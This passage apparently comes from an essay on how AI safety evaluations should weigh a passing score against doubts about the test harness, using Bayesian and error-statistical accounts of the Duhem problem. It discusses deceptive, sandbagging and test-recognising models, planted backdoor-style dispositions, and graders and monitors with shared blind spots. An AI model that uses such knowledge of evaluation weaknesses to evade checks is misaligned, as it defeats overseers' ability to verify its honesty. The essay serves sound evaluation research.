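The total, 0.746, is the probability of a pass. Dividing each product by this total gives the posteriors, as Bayes' theorem requires. The company then adds up the posteriors of the combinations in which H is true to find the new probability of H. Gershman (2018) calls this step the crux of the Bayesian answer to Duhem in *How to never be wrong*. The probability of H rises from 0.70 to 0.89, while that of A falls from 0.80 to 0.75.

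So the company should be more confident in M and slightly less confident in its own test. The probability that both claims are true still rose from 0.56 to 0.71, so a result can support a conjunction while counting against one of its members. A became less probable because much of its prior probability came from the case in which the harness works and M is dishonest, and the pass almost eliminated that case.

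There is still an 11 percent chance that M is dishonest, and if it is, the harness has about a 70 percent chance of being broken. Someone who wants to reduce the risk further should therefore check the harness before writing more scenarios for it. The pass was equally likely under "honest model, working harness" and "dishonest model, broken harness", so the company should still think the first about nine times as probable as the second, as it did before the test.

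A failing score would have lowered the probability of H to 0.14. It would have raised the probability of A to 0.96, whereas a pass lowered it, because a harness that passes nearly everything would hardly ever produce a failing score.

Suppose instead that a broken harness passes half of everything, as it might if the grader's verdicts were random, and that the other numbers stay the same. After a pass, H rises to 0.92 and A rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The company's prior beliefs and score haven't changed, but the pass now counts in favour of the harness, because this kind of fault would probably have shown up.

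### When a pass confirms the harness

The difference between the two cases follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives

P(A | pass) = P(A) × P(pass | A) / P(pass).

The probability of A therefore rises only if P(pass | A) is greater than P(pass). But P(pass) is a weighted average of P(pass | A) and P(pass | not A), so P(pass | A) is greater than P(pass) only when it is greater than P(pass | not A). A pass confirms an auxiliary assumption if and only if a pass is more probable when the assumption is true than when it is false.

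With a working harness, the probability of a pass is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695. With a faulty harness, it is 0.95 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. A pass therefore lowers the probability of A in the first case and raises it in the second. In the terms used earlier, A failed toward a pass in the first case and toward a fail in the second.

The direction can also depend on what someone thinks of the model. Because 0.695 is an average over honest and dishonest versions of M, a person who expects M to be dishonest will calculate a lower figure. Suppose a sceptic gives H a prior of only 0.20 and agrees with the company about everything else.

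| Prior for H | If a broken harness passes 95 percent | If a broken harness passes 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (company) | H 0.89, A 0.75 | H 0.92, A 0.85 |
| 0.20 (sceptic) | H 0.47, A 0.53 | H 0.54, A 0.68 |

In the right-hand column, the same pass makes the company trust the harness more and the sceptic trust it less, because the sceptic expected a working harness to fail the model. The changeover comes at a prior of about 0.47. The left-hand column has no changeover, and the probability of A falls for anyone who has any doubt about M. When a fault produces passes almost regardless of the model, the company and the sceptic can agree that the pass counts against the harness, even if they disagree about M.

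They can also agree on how strongly the pass supports H. In the first case, a dishonest M has a 0.27 chance of passing, mostly because the harness may be broken. The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is therefore 0.95/0.27, or about 3.5. The ratio would be 9.5 if everyone were certain that the harness worked.

Doubt about the harness also limits how high this ratio can go. Suppose the evaluators improve the test until a working version catches every dishonest model. There is still a 20 percent chance that the harness is broken, and a broken one passes dishonest and honest models equally often, so the ratio can't exceed 5. Any number of passes from the same harness would therefore leave H at no more than about 0.92. If the company could instead raise its justified confidence in the harness from 0.80 to 0.95, the ratio for a single pass would be about 6.7 and the limit would rise to 20.

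### Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable instruments

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, had already worked out a general model of this kind. They ask how much a report from a doubtful instrument can confirm a hypothesis. In their model, a hypothesis has prior probability h. It makes some observable consequence more probable: the consequence occurs with probability p if the hypothesis is true and q if it is false. An instrument reports whether the consequence occurred. With probability r the instrument is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise it is what they call a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability a, whatever happened. The posterior probability of the hypothesis after a positive report is then

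h(pr + a(1 − r)) / [(hp + (1 − h)q)r + a(1 − r)].

The calculation for M is an instance of this, in which the consequence is that M behaves acceptably during the test and a positive report is a pass. With h at 0.70, p at 0.95, q at 0.10 and r at 0.80, the result is 0.89 when a is 0.95 and 0.92 when a is 0.50.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a positive report raises the probability that the instrument is reliable only if the consequence was more probable than a, the rate at which a broken instrument gives positive reports. They don't state this rule about auxiliaries as a theorem, but it follows directly from the model, and one of their examples illustrates it. The hypothesis has a prior of only 0.1, and the instrument has a 0.26 chance of being reliable and gives positive reports half the time if it isn't. A positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.16 but lowers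 the probability that the instrument is reliable to about 0.07, because a reliable instrument was much less likely to give that report than a broken one.

They also found that when one instrument reports positively on two different consequences of a hypothesis, the second report sometimes lowers the probability of the hypothesis. This happens when the instrument was doubtful to begin with, a broken instrument would nearly always give a positive report, and the consequences were improbable even if the hypothesis was true. Two positive reports are then stronger evidence that the instrument is broken than that the hypothesis is true. Safety evaluators probably don't need to worry much about this effect, because Bovens and Hartmann show that it can't happen if p + q is greater than a. Honest models nearly always behave acceptably in a reasonable test, so p is close to 1 and the condition will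 usually hold.

The randomizer itself is a more serious limitation. Claveau objects to it in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, and Bovens and Hartmann grant that the idealization is somewhat implausible. It matters most when evaluators repeat a test. In the earlier example, a broken harness passes half of everything. If it decides each evaluation by a fresh coin toss, two passes in a row are good evidence that the harness isn't broken, and they raise H to 0.97 and A to 0.91. But half of all broken harnesses may pass every model while the other half fail every model. The first pass then rules out the harnesses that fail everything, but the second can't rule out the rest. After the second pass, H reaches only 0.95, and A slips from 0.85 to 0.84.

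Software faults seem more likely to be of this second, systematic kind. Bovens and Hartmann mention a related case that their model excludes, in which an instrument accurately measures something other than what it is supposed to measure. Agreement between its reports is then no evidence about the intended quantity. For example, a grader that was actually responding to the polite tone of M's summaries would give very consistent scores.

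### When the model and the test share a weakness

All these calculations treat H and A as independent. Bovens and Hartmann complain that Bayesians usually make this assumption when they discuss Duhem, although it fits badly with the holism that inspired the problem. They write that there is always the fear that hypothesis and auxiliary "come out of the same deceitful family." The same worry applies to a grader that shares its training, and perhaps its blind spots, with the model it grades.

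Suppose the harness is more likely to fail when M is dishonest. A has a probability of 0.95 if M is honest but 0.45 if M is dishonest, perhaps because the training that makes a model dishonest also makes it good at recognising tests. The overall prior for A is still 0.80, and a broken harness still passes 95 percent of models. A pass now raises the probability of H from 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.89 when A and H were independent. The company would get the higher figure if it considered how often the harness works overall but not how often it works on dishonest models.

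Bovens and Hartmann found the same pattern in their model. When a hypothesis is probable, a positive report confirms it more if the support for the instrument is independent of the hypothesis. When the hypothesis is improbable, dependence can help, because a surprising report doesn't lower confidence in the instrument as much. Companies generally test models that they expect to pass, so dependence usually makes a pass confirm less.

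Later work in this tradition has applied similar models to medical research, where the source of the evidence may have a stake in the result. An article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science discusses sponsored studies. In such models, the evidence changes one's belief in the reliability of its source as well as in the hypothesis. A company that evaluates its own product is in much the same position as a study's sponsor.

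### Where the probabilities come from

The best-known Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem began with an episode in astronomy. The moon appeared to be speeding up very slowly, and Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this. Astronomers considered the result a triumph for the theory. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and correcting it meant that the same observations contradicted the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was changing the earth's rotation enough to affect the result.

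Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this was rational, even though it looks like favouritism. He gives Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. He estimates that only about 2 percent of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, would have predicted such an effect without some outside disturbance. After the failed prediction, the probability of the theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls to about 0.003.

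The auxiliary takes nearly all the blame even when it starts out more probable than the theory. Dorling checked this by exchanging the priors. With the theory at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and the auxiliary to 0.067. Newton's theory kept most of its probability because rival theories could not explain the observations either. Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Most rival theories led people to expect the rise that occurred, so the failed prediction severely damaged Marx's theory.

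A passing evaluation needs the same comparison, but to assign credit instead of blame. The claim that M is honest gains a lot of credit only if the pass would be improbable under rival claims, which is the condition Meehl added to his formula.

Gershman concludes from this kind of analysis that people with strong beliefs can be rational when they explain away bad news. This partly defends companies that investigate their harness only after a failing score. Suppose a company is 95 percent sure of M and 80 percent sure of a harness that, if broken, passes half of everything. After a failing score, it should still be 76 percent sure of M but only 43 percent sure of the harness, so it is right to inspect the harness first. The defence fails if a broken harness would pass nearly everything, because a failing score should then raise the company's confidence in the harness to 88 percent and lower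 its confidence in M to 57 percent. Both results depend on the company's initial 95 percent confidence in M being justified.

Philosophers disagree about how much Dorling achieved. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, two leading Bayesians, took his examples to show that the Bayesian model of science is essentially correct, and claimed that no rival method could even begin to solve Duhem's problem. John Earman called the solution a "highly qualified success." The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who reports both verdicts, argues that the Bayesian approach does not solve the problem.

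Michael Strevens, himself a Bayesian, objected in *A Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. The objection has some merit. One input to the calculation is the probability of the result if the theory is true and the auxiliary is false. Someone who doubts that evidence can divide the blame will also doubt that this probability has a correct value, and once a value is chosen, the division follows by arithmetic.

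Strevens proposed to isolate the effect of one fact, which is that the evidence has refuted the conjunction of the hypothesis h and the auxiliary a. In Gershman's statement of the result, the new probability of h is

P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h)P(h)).

This formula requires only the probabilities people assigned before the test. The more probable of the two claims loses less, which seems fair. But Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman (2005) replied in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* that the idealization behind it is much stronger than it appears and oversimplifies the problem.

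Strevens's idealization ignores how well the rivals to Newton's theory predicted the observations, which Dorling considered the decisive fact in his example of the astronomers. With Dorling's priors of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, Strevens's formula puts the theory at 0.78 and the auxiliary at 0.13 after the failed prediction, compared with Dorling's 0.897 and 0.003.

Strevens's formula can even get the direction wrong when applied to M, because it lowers the probability of both claims after any failed prediction. If M had failed the ledger test, the formula would have put H at 0.32 and A at 0.55, while the full calculation raised A to 0.96 because a harness that passes nearly everything would hardly ever fail M. This criticism isn't quite fair to Strevens, who said that the formula doesn't apply when evidence bears on a hypothesis other than by refuting the conjunction.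 Gershman thinks such exceptions are probably rare, but they seem to be normal in safety evaluation, because nearly every way a harness can break makes one score more likely than the other.

Sober's more basic objection is that many of the probabilities have no objective meaning. If the probability of Newton's theory, given that there are seven planets, is only one person's degree of belief, the calculation gives other people no reason to divide the blame as that person does. The company's prior of 0.70 for H is open to this objection. It isn't a frequency, since M was not drawn at random from a large population of models of which 70 percent were honest.

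The objection also applies to some of the likelihoods. "M is dishonest" covers many possible models. One that forges invoices in a third of its runs would almost never pass a working ledger test, while one that forges them in slightly more than 1 percent of its runs would pass quite often. The figure of 0.10 is an average over all such models, weighted by how probable each one is, and these weights are as hard to justify as the prior. Sober's tuberculosis example avoids this problem because Newman either has the disease or doesn't, and the companies have measured how the test performs in both cases.

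A Bayesian can reply that some conclusions hold even when the priors change a lot. The company and the sceptic disagreed about H by fifty percentage points, but both should have trusted M more after the pass. If a broken harness would pass nearly everything, both should have trusted the harness less. Dorling likewise asked that the main features of his results not depend on the exact numbers. This is a reasonable standard for safety claims too. The claim that H now has a probability of 0.89 doesn't meet it, because a developer who published that figure would be reporting its own prior confidence as much as the test result.

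Some of the other numbers can come from evidence. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) surveyed the proposed solutions and concluded that each works by adding information about the system under test that the logic of the failed prediction does not contain. For a passing evaluation, the most useful addition would be the rate at which the harness passes dishonest models. Evaluators can estimate this rate by running the harness on models they have trained to misbehave. The estimate would not depend on the company's confidence in M or the sceptic's doubts.

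## The view that each part of the test can be checked on its own

Running the harness on models trained to misbehave tests an auxiliary assumption separately from the claim about M. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) thinks scientists regularly solve Duhem's problem with separate experiments of this kind. She sees little use in the Bayesian calculations, because swapping all of Dorling's numbers, including the likelihoods, gives the opposite verdict, that Newton's theory is at fault. The astronomers needed evidence about tidal friction itself, which their prior beliefs could not supply.

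### Severe tests

Mayo counts a result as good evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test. The result must fit the claim, and the test must have had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false. That probability is the test's severity. It describes the testing procedure, so it doesn't require assigning a probability to the claim.

Suppose the grader in the ledger test catches nine forgeries in ten and never flags an honest run. If the runs are independent, a model that forged invoices in 1 percent of them would get more than M's four flags about 95 percent of the time. The claim that M forges in less than 1 percent of runs in these scenarios has therefore passed a severe test. But if the grader catches only one forgery in twenty, a model that forged invoices in 8 percent of its runs would get more than four flags only 37 percent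 of the time.

How severely a score tests a claim depends on the claim. For example, M's four flags severely test the claim that the grader doesn't flag far too readily, but they don't test whether it catches most forgeries.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, raised this problem about the system card for Claude 4, the document in which Anthropic reported its safety tests. The writer suspected that Anthropic would have reported much the same findings about a model that was deceiving it. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the card.

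Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to judge from the effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel. Mayo accepts the comparison but points out that a doctor who suspects strep throat can run a strep test without first listing every other cause of a sore throat or saying how probable each one is. Evaluators can likewise test for a fault in the grader without a complete list of faults, which they will never have.

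Mayo's main example is the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing near the sun would bend twice as much as Newton's law implied, and Arthur Eddington and other astronomers observed the larger bending. Defenders of Newton came to accept the observation but looked for another cause. One proposal was that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which acted as a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a large drop in temperature, which nobody had observed, and that the effect would have been far too small. They could argue this without first deciding between Newton and Einstein. The debate over such proposals lasted about three years, and Newton's defenders could not make any of them work.

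The argument about size also applies to the ledger test. If M forged invoices in 80 of its 1,000 runs, a poor grader could explain the four flags only if it missed 95 percent of the forgeries. Suppose the evaluators write 100 forgeries of their own and the grader misses ten. The grader is imperfect, but a 10 percent miss rate is far too low to explain why 80 forgeries produced only four flags. A critic might reply that M's forgeries are subtler than the evaluators'. Mayo puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes such an explanation to save a hypothesis. When a company wants to sell a model, it seems fairer to put the burden on the company, at least if the critic can describe what the subtler forgeries would look like.

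Discounting a bad result can be legitimate by this standard. Eddington discounted one set of photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, that agreed with Newton's prediction. The astronomers had noted a serious change of focus when they developed the plates, and they attributed it to the sun's heat expanding the mirror unevenly. Their method of analysis required them to know the change of focus to within 0.03 millimetres, and they did not know it that precisely. Newton's defenders had a strong motive to object but found no grounds to do so. A company that blames a misconfigured harness for a failing score should be able to produce evidence of the same kind.

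Severity alone isn't enough to decide whether to release M. Suppose that 99 of every 100 models trained the way M was are forgers, and that the test catches 90 percent of forgers and passes 95 percent of honest models. The test is fairly severe, but a model that passes it still has only about a 9 percent chance of being honest. Mayo could correctly answer that nobody knows this frequency for M. The company can get the test's error rates from experiments on the harness, as she recommends, but to decide on release it also has to judge how likely its training was to go wrong.

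### Reliable enough for the question

If auxiliary assumptions are tools, as Dethier argues, they only have to be reliable enough for the job. The pendulum formula ignores the width of the swing, which makes the calculated strength of gravity wrong by about 0.1 percent when the pendulum swings 5 degrees to either side, and by about 7.5 percent at 45 degrees. Gravity is only about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator, so a wide swing could have ruined the comparison between Newton's theory and Huygens's. A narrow swing, kept the same everywhere, had almost no effect on it.

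A grader that wrongly flags four honest runs in a thousand is similarly accurate enough to distinguish a model that forges in 8 percent of its runs from one that never does. It cannot show whether M forges once in 10,000 runs, because the false flags would outnumber the real ones. Evaluators can also correct for an error they know about. Dethier's example is a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees Fahrenheit too high, which is usable once its owner subtracts the 20 degrees. If a grader misses half of all forgeries, evaluators can double its count, provided it misses half of M's forgeries too.

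Some errors matter less when evaluators only compare two models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. A grader that misses half of each model's forgeries can still rank the models correctly. The ranking will be wrong if the newer model's forgeries are so much more skilful that the grader misses nearly all of them.

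Dethier allows that some tools can't be checked separately. People can sometimes check a tool by using it for the same job in a setting where they have other ways to judge its results, or by giving the job to a different tool and comparing the results. When they can do neither, they have to judge a larger group of tools together, and something like Duhem's holism is correct for that group.

### Calibrating with planted models

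A planted model is one that researchers have deliberately trained to have a bad disposition or a hidden ability. To calibrate the ledger test, the company would train twenty copies of M to forge invoices, each under different circumstances. One might forge whenever the books are due, and another only when the auditor seems inattentive. Someone then has to confirm, without using the harness, that each copy does forge. The evaluators run every copy through the same 200 scenarios, with the same grader and pass line, and count how many fail.

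Suppose the harness catches 18 of the 20. Its estimated sensitivity, the share of bad cases it flags, is then 90 percent. If 95 percent of safe models pass, a safe model is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, times as likely to pass as a forger. By Bayes' rule, M's pass raises the probability that M is honest from 0.70 to 0.96. If the harness catches only six of the 20, the ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and M's pass on the 1,000 runs raises the probability only to 0.76.

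| Planted forgers caught | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that M is honest (range over the interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% (12–54%) | 1.4 | 0.76 (0.72–0.83) |
| 18 of 20 | 90% (68–99%) | 9.5 | 0.96 (0.87–0.99) |
| 90 of 100 | 90% (82–95%) | 9.5 | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |

Twenty models give a rough estimate. Even a harness that caught all twenty could have a true sensitivity as low as 83 percent.

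The planted models test the whole harness, so the evaluators can discover faults they had not thought of. A disconnected grader, a broken ledger tool or a set of trivial scenarios would all reduce the number of forgers caught. In the earlier calculation, a 20 percent chance that the harness was broken limited the likelihood ratio of a pass to at most 5. A harness that has just caught 18 forgers is evidently not broken in that way, so the limit no longer applies, as long as nobody changes the harness before testing M.

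Ideally, the people running the test shouldn't know which models are planted. Evaluators tend to investigate bad scores and leave good ones alone, but when a planted forger passes, whoever planted it knows that the good score is wrong. In 2010, a few physicists at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, did something similar by secretly adding a false signal to the data. Their colleagues spent about six months analysing it before they learned that it was artificial.

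### What audits of planted models have found

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 planted models in *AuditBench*, compared with only a handful in earlier work. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers used two further methods to train them not to. All 56 still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model.

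The auditor was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each planted model and, in most set-ups, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for each planted model in each of 13 set-ups.

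With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many pieces of text for the model with the planted behaviour to continue. The method used to plant the behaviour mattered about as much as the tool. Across all the set-ups, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

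If a safety evaluation caught bad models at the 35.5 percent rate, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. That would be a harsh estimate for the ledger test, because its evaluators know what they are looking for, whereas the auditor in AuditBench had to work it out. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, is a closer comparison. Researchers specify a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour appears (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). In Anthropic's tests, Bloom distinguished production Claude models from versions instructed to show a quirk for nine of the ten quirks tested, the exception being self-promotion. But these quirks came from instructions in the prompt, so they were probably easier to detect than behaviours a model has learned in training and learned to conceal.

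AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't measure how often an audit raises a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities on certain tests. The other three were clean, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify which models were hiding abilities. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly flagging all three clean models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

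Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but their result shows why counting the planted models caught is not enough. A harness that fails every model would catch all twenty forgers. The ratio of 9.5 for M's pass assumed that 95 percent of safe models pass, and it would fall to 4 if only 40 percent did. Evaluators therefore also need some models they know to be safe. These are harder to make than forgers, because training a model to be honest does not establish that it is.

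### Changing the parts in combination

If the harness misses most of the planted forgers, the evaluators still have to find out why. Replacing one part at a time may not reveal the cause, because a fault in one part can conceal a fault in another. In a crossed design, they try every combination of original and replacement parts.

In the capability version of the ledger test, the evaluators try to get M to produce a forged ledger good enough to deceive an auditor. They have two graders to judge the forgeries, two sets of prompts, and two methods of elicitation (plain prompting and further training), which makes eight combinations. The invented figures below are the percentages of attempts that the graders judged successful, and the pass line is 2 percent.

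| | Plain prompting | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| First grader, first prompts | 1 | 4 |
| First grader, second prompts | 1 | 6 |
| Second grader, first prompts | 1 | 12 |
| Second grader, second prompts | 1 | 14 |

The company used the first grader, the first prompts and plain prompting, and M passed with a score of 1 percent. If the evaluators replace only the grader, the score remains 1 percent, and they may conclude that the first grader was fine. But when M is trained further, the second grader counts more than twice as many successes as the first. The first grader apparently misses skilful forgeries, and under plain prompting M produced too few for anyone to notice the error.

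The evaluators can also divide up the variance, which measures how far the eight scores spread around their average of 5. The squared distances from that average add up to 196. Further training raises the average score from 1 to 9, so each elicitation method's average is 4 points from the overall average, and elicitation accounts for 8 × 4² = 128 of the 196, or 65 percent. The choice of grader accounts for 16 percent, and another 16 percent comes from the interaction between grader and elicitation, which is how much the effect of one depends on the other. The prompts account for the remaining 2 percent. The company should therefore improve its elicitation first, then find out which grader is right, and leave the prompts alone.

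These shares depend on which alternatives the evaluators chose. Adding an extremely strict grader would increase the grader's share without revealing anything new about M. A part that is the same in all eight combinations gets no share of the variance, however bad it is, so if every combination uses the same unconvincing simulated firm, this experiment will not reveal the problem.

AuditBench largely uses a crossed design, and it found strong interactions. One of its tools gave the auditor transcripts from Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic that tests models in simulated conversations. With these transcripts, the overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. But the auditor found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The transcripts drew the auditor's attention to some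 behaviours and away from others, but the average alone would make the tool look slightly harmful.

### Several traits measured by several methods

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed another check in 1959. They worried that a score on a personality test might reflect the method of testing more than the person's character, so they suggested measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree better than measurements of different traits by the same method, which have only the method in common.

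A company could do this by measuring two traits, falsifying records and flattering users, in forty models. It would measure each trait once in simulations graded by a model, and once by having people review the models' behavior in real use. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Correlation across forty models | Scores reflect the traits | Scores reflect the method |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification in simulation and in real use | 0.70 | 0.25 |
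| Flattery in simulation and in real use | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Falsification and flattery, both in simulation | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Falsification and flattery, both in real use | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the right-hand column, models that do well on one simulated test tend to do well on the other, but neither test predicts real behaviour well. Perhaps some models recognise simulations and behave well in all of them, or the grader favours a certain style of writing. The last row shows that dishonesty and flattery hardly go together in real use, so a real link between the two traits is unlikely to explain the pattern.

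This check needs many models. Few companies have forty to compare, though they could include planted models and earlier versions to reach that number. The check also needs methods that are as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske used "reliability" for agreement between very similar methods and "validity" for agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two simulations that differ only in the name of the firm can therefore show reliability but not validity.

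### Are planted dispositions too easy to find?

All calibration with planted models assumes that a harness catches natural dispositions about as often as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues doubt that this holds for their own models. They trained each one on a single behaviour, and earlier research found that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A disposition that arises by accident over months of training may be more diffuse. Anthropic raised the same doubt about its "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a certain trigger. A simple measurement of their internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave, but Anthropic said it was an open question whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive naturally.

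The bias can also run the other way. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model deliberately trained to underperform can be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident. The deliberately trained model doesn't have to reason about its strategy, so it won't write out reasoning that might reveal it.

If the harness catches 90 percent of planted forgers but only 45 percent of natural ones, M's pass raises the probability that it is honest to 0.80, not 0.96. Nobody knows how much lower the catch rate for natural forgers is, but AuditBench suggests that the gap could be large, since changing only the training method more than halved the auditor's success rate.

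I would therefore put more weight on a bad calibration result than on a good one. A harness that misses crude forgers the company made itself is unlikely to catch subtle natural ones. If it does catch them, it has passed a necessary test, and the company can then make the planted models harder to find. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* offers an obvious candidate for a harder model.

In that 2026 study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute looked for models that sabotage safety research. They acknowledge that they could have missed a model that does so only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. Someone could train a model to behave that way and run it through the same evaluation.

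Natural failures also provide some evidence when evaluators learn of them by other means. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. Evaluators can't calculate a detection rate from such misses, because nobody knows how many natural failures there were in total. But each miss is a real case that the harness should have caught, and evaluators can rerun the harness on it after every repair.

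### Checks that fail together

Suppose a company uses three checks, each of which misses 10 percent of dishonest models. If the misses are independent, all three checks will miss only 1 in 1,000 dishonest models. But if half of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three will miss about 5 percent of dishonest models, fifty times as many.

This worry is realistic because language models now carry out much of an evaluation. In Petri, as Anthropic describes it, an "auditor" model simulates the scenarios and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the same model also wrote the scenarios, what it recognizes as forgery would determine which temptations M faced, how the simulated auditor replied, and what the grader flagged. A kind of forgery that the model didn't recognize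 could be missed at every stage.

Planted models can have the same weakness. In AuditBench, one Claude model wrote the conversations used to train the behaviour into half the models, and another Claude model did the auditing. This could have made the behaviours easier to recognise, but there is no sign that it did, since the models trained on those conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents. Still, a calibration is more convincing if the people who make the planted models use different tools from the people who test them.

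Anthropic advises evaluators to consider scoring with a different model from the one they are testing, and to read a sample of transcripts by hand. A model from another developer helps, but it was probably trained on much of the same text, so its errors won't be fully independent. Evaluators can measure the overlap by giving both graders the same known forgeries and counting how many both miss. If each grader misses ten of 100 and their errors are independent, about one forgery should get past both. If eight get past both, the second grader adds very little, since it catches only two of the ten that the first missed.

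Experiments by the same team can also share a weakness. Anthropic told METR that a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

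### Collins's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that checking an instrument can be circular. A good gravitational-wave detector gives the right results, but in the 1970s physicists did not know whether the right result was to detect waves or to detect nothing, because they did not know whether detectable waves were reaching the earth. To find out, they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. His example was Joseph Weber, who reported waves that other groups could not find. Collins thought that experiments alone had not ended the dispute.

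Allan Franklin, a physicist and a historian and philosopher of physics, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that calibration can break the circle. Physicists calibrate an instrument by giving it a substitute signal whose correct reading they know. For example, before measuring unknown spectral lines, they can check that the spectrometer reproduces the known lines of hydrogen. Weber's critics put pulses of energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis recovered the pulses better than his did. Weber objected that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Some critics then tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also discovered that a mistake about time zones had led him to report simultaneous signals from two detectors whose recordings were more than four hours apart.

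Planted models correspond to the calibration pulses, and the objection that planted dispositions may differ from natural ones corresponds to Weber's. Franklin's reply shows how to deal with it. Calibration doesn't prove that the substitute resembles the real thing, but it lets the critic point to a specific difference, which the evaluators can then test. They can also repeat the check that embarrassed Weber by running the harness where there is nothing to find. For example, if a grader reports forged invoices in transcripts that contain no invoices, it needs repair.

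How serious the regress is depends on what the evaluators are looking for. An accountant can read a transcript and recognise a forged invoice without trusting the harness, so the ledger test has a source of right answers outside itself. Anthropic's sabotage report made a claim that is much harder to check, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain". There is no agreed natural example of a model with well-hidden goals, so people who plant such goals have to guess what a natural case would look like.

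### When to stop checking

Each check has its own assumptions, and an evaluator could keep testing them forever. The evaluator can reasonably stop when no plausible result of the next check would change the decision. Suppose the company will release M only if the probability that M is honest is at least 0.90. After catching 18 of 20 planted forgers, the company estimates this probability at 0.96, but the interval extends down to 0.87, so planting more forgers is worthwhile. After it catches 90 of 100, the interval extends down only to 0.93. More forgers of the same kind are then unlikely to affect the decision, and the company should instead try a different kind of forger or a grader from another developer.

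The company can also ignore faults that are too small to explain the pass, and faults that would have made M fail. Dethier remarks that a thermometer outside a window doesn't have to work on the surface of the sun. Similarly, a grader for bookkeeping only has to work on bookkeeping. If the company later sells M to hospitals, it will have to check the grader again on medical records.

Someone who still doubts the result should be able to name a fault and say how it would have changed the score. But if the same model ran all the checks, the company shouldn't stop checking merely because they agreed. In that case, an accountant who spends a day reading fifty transcripts may be more useful than another thousand automated runs.

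## Whether the grader produced the pass

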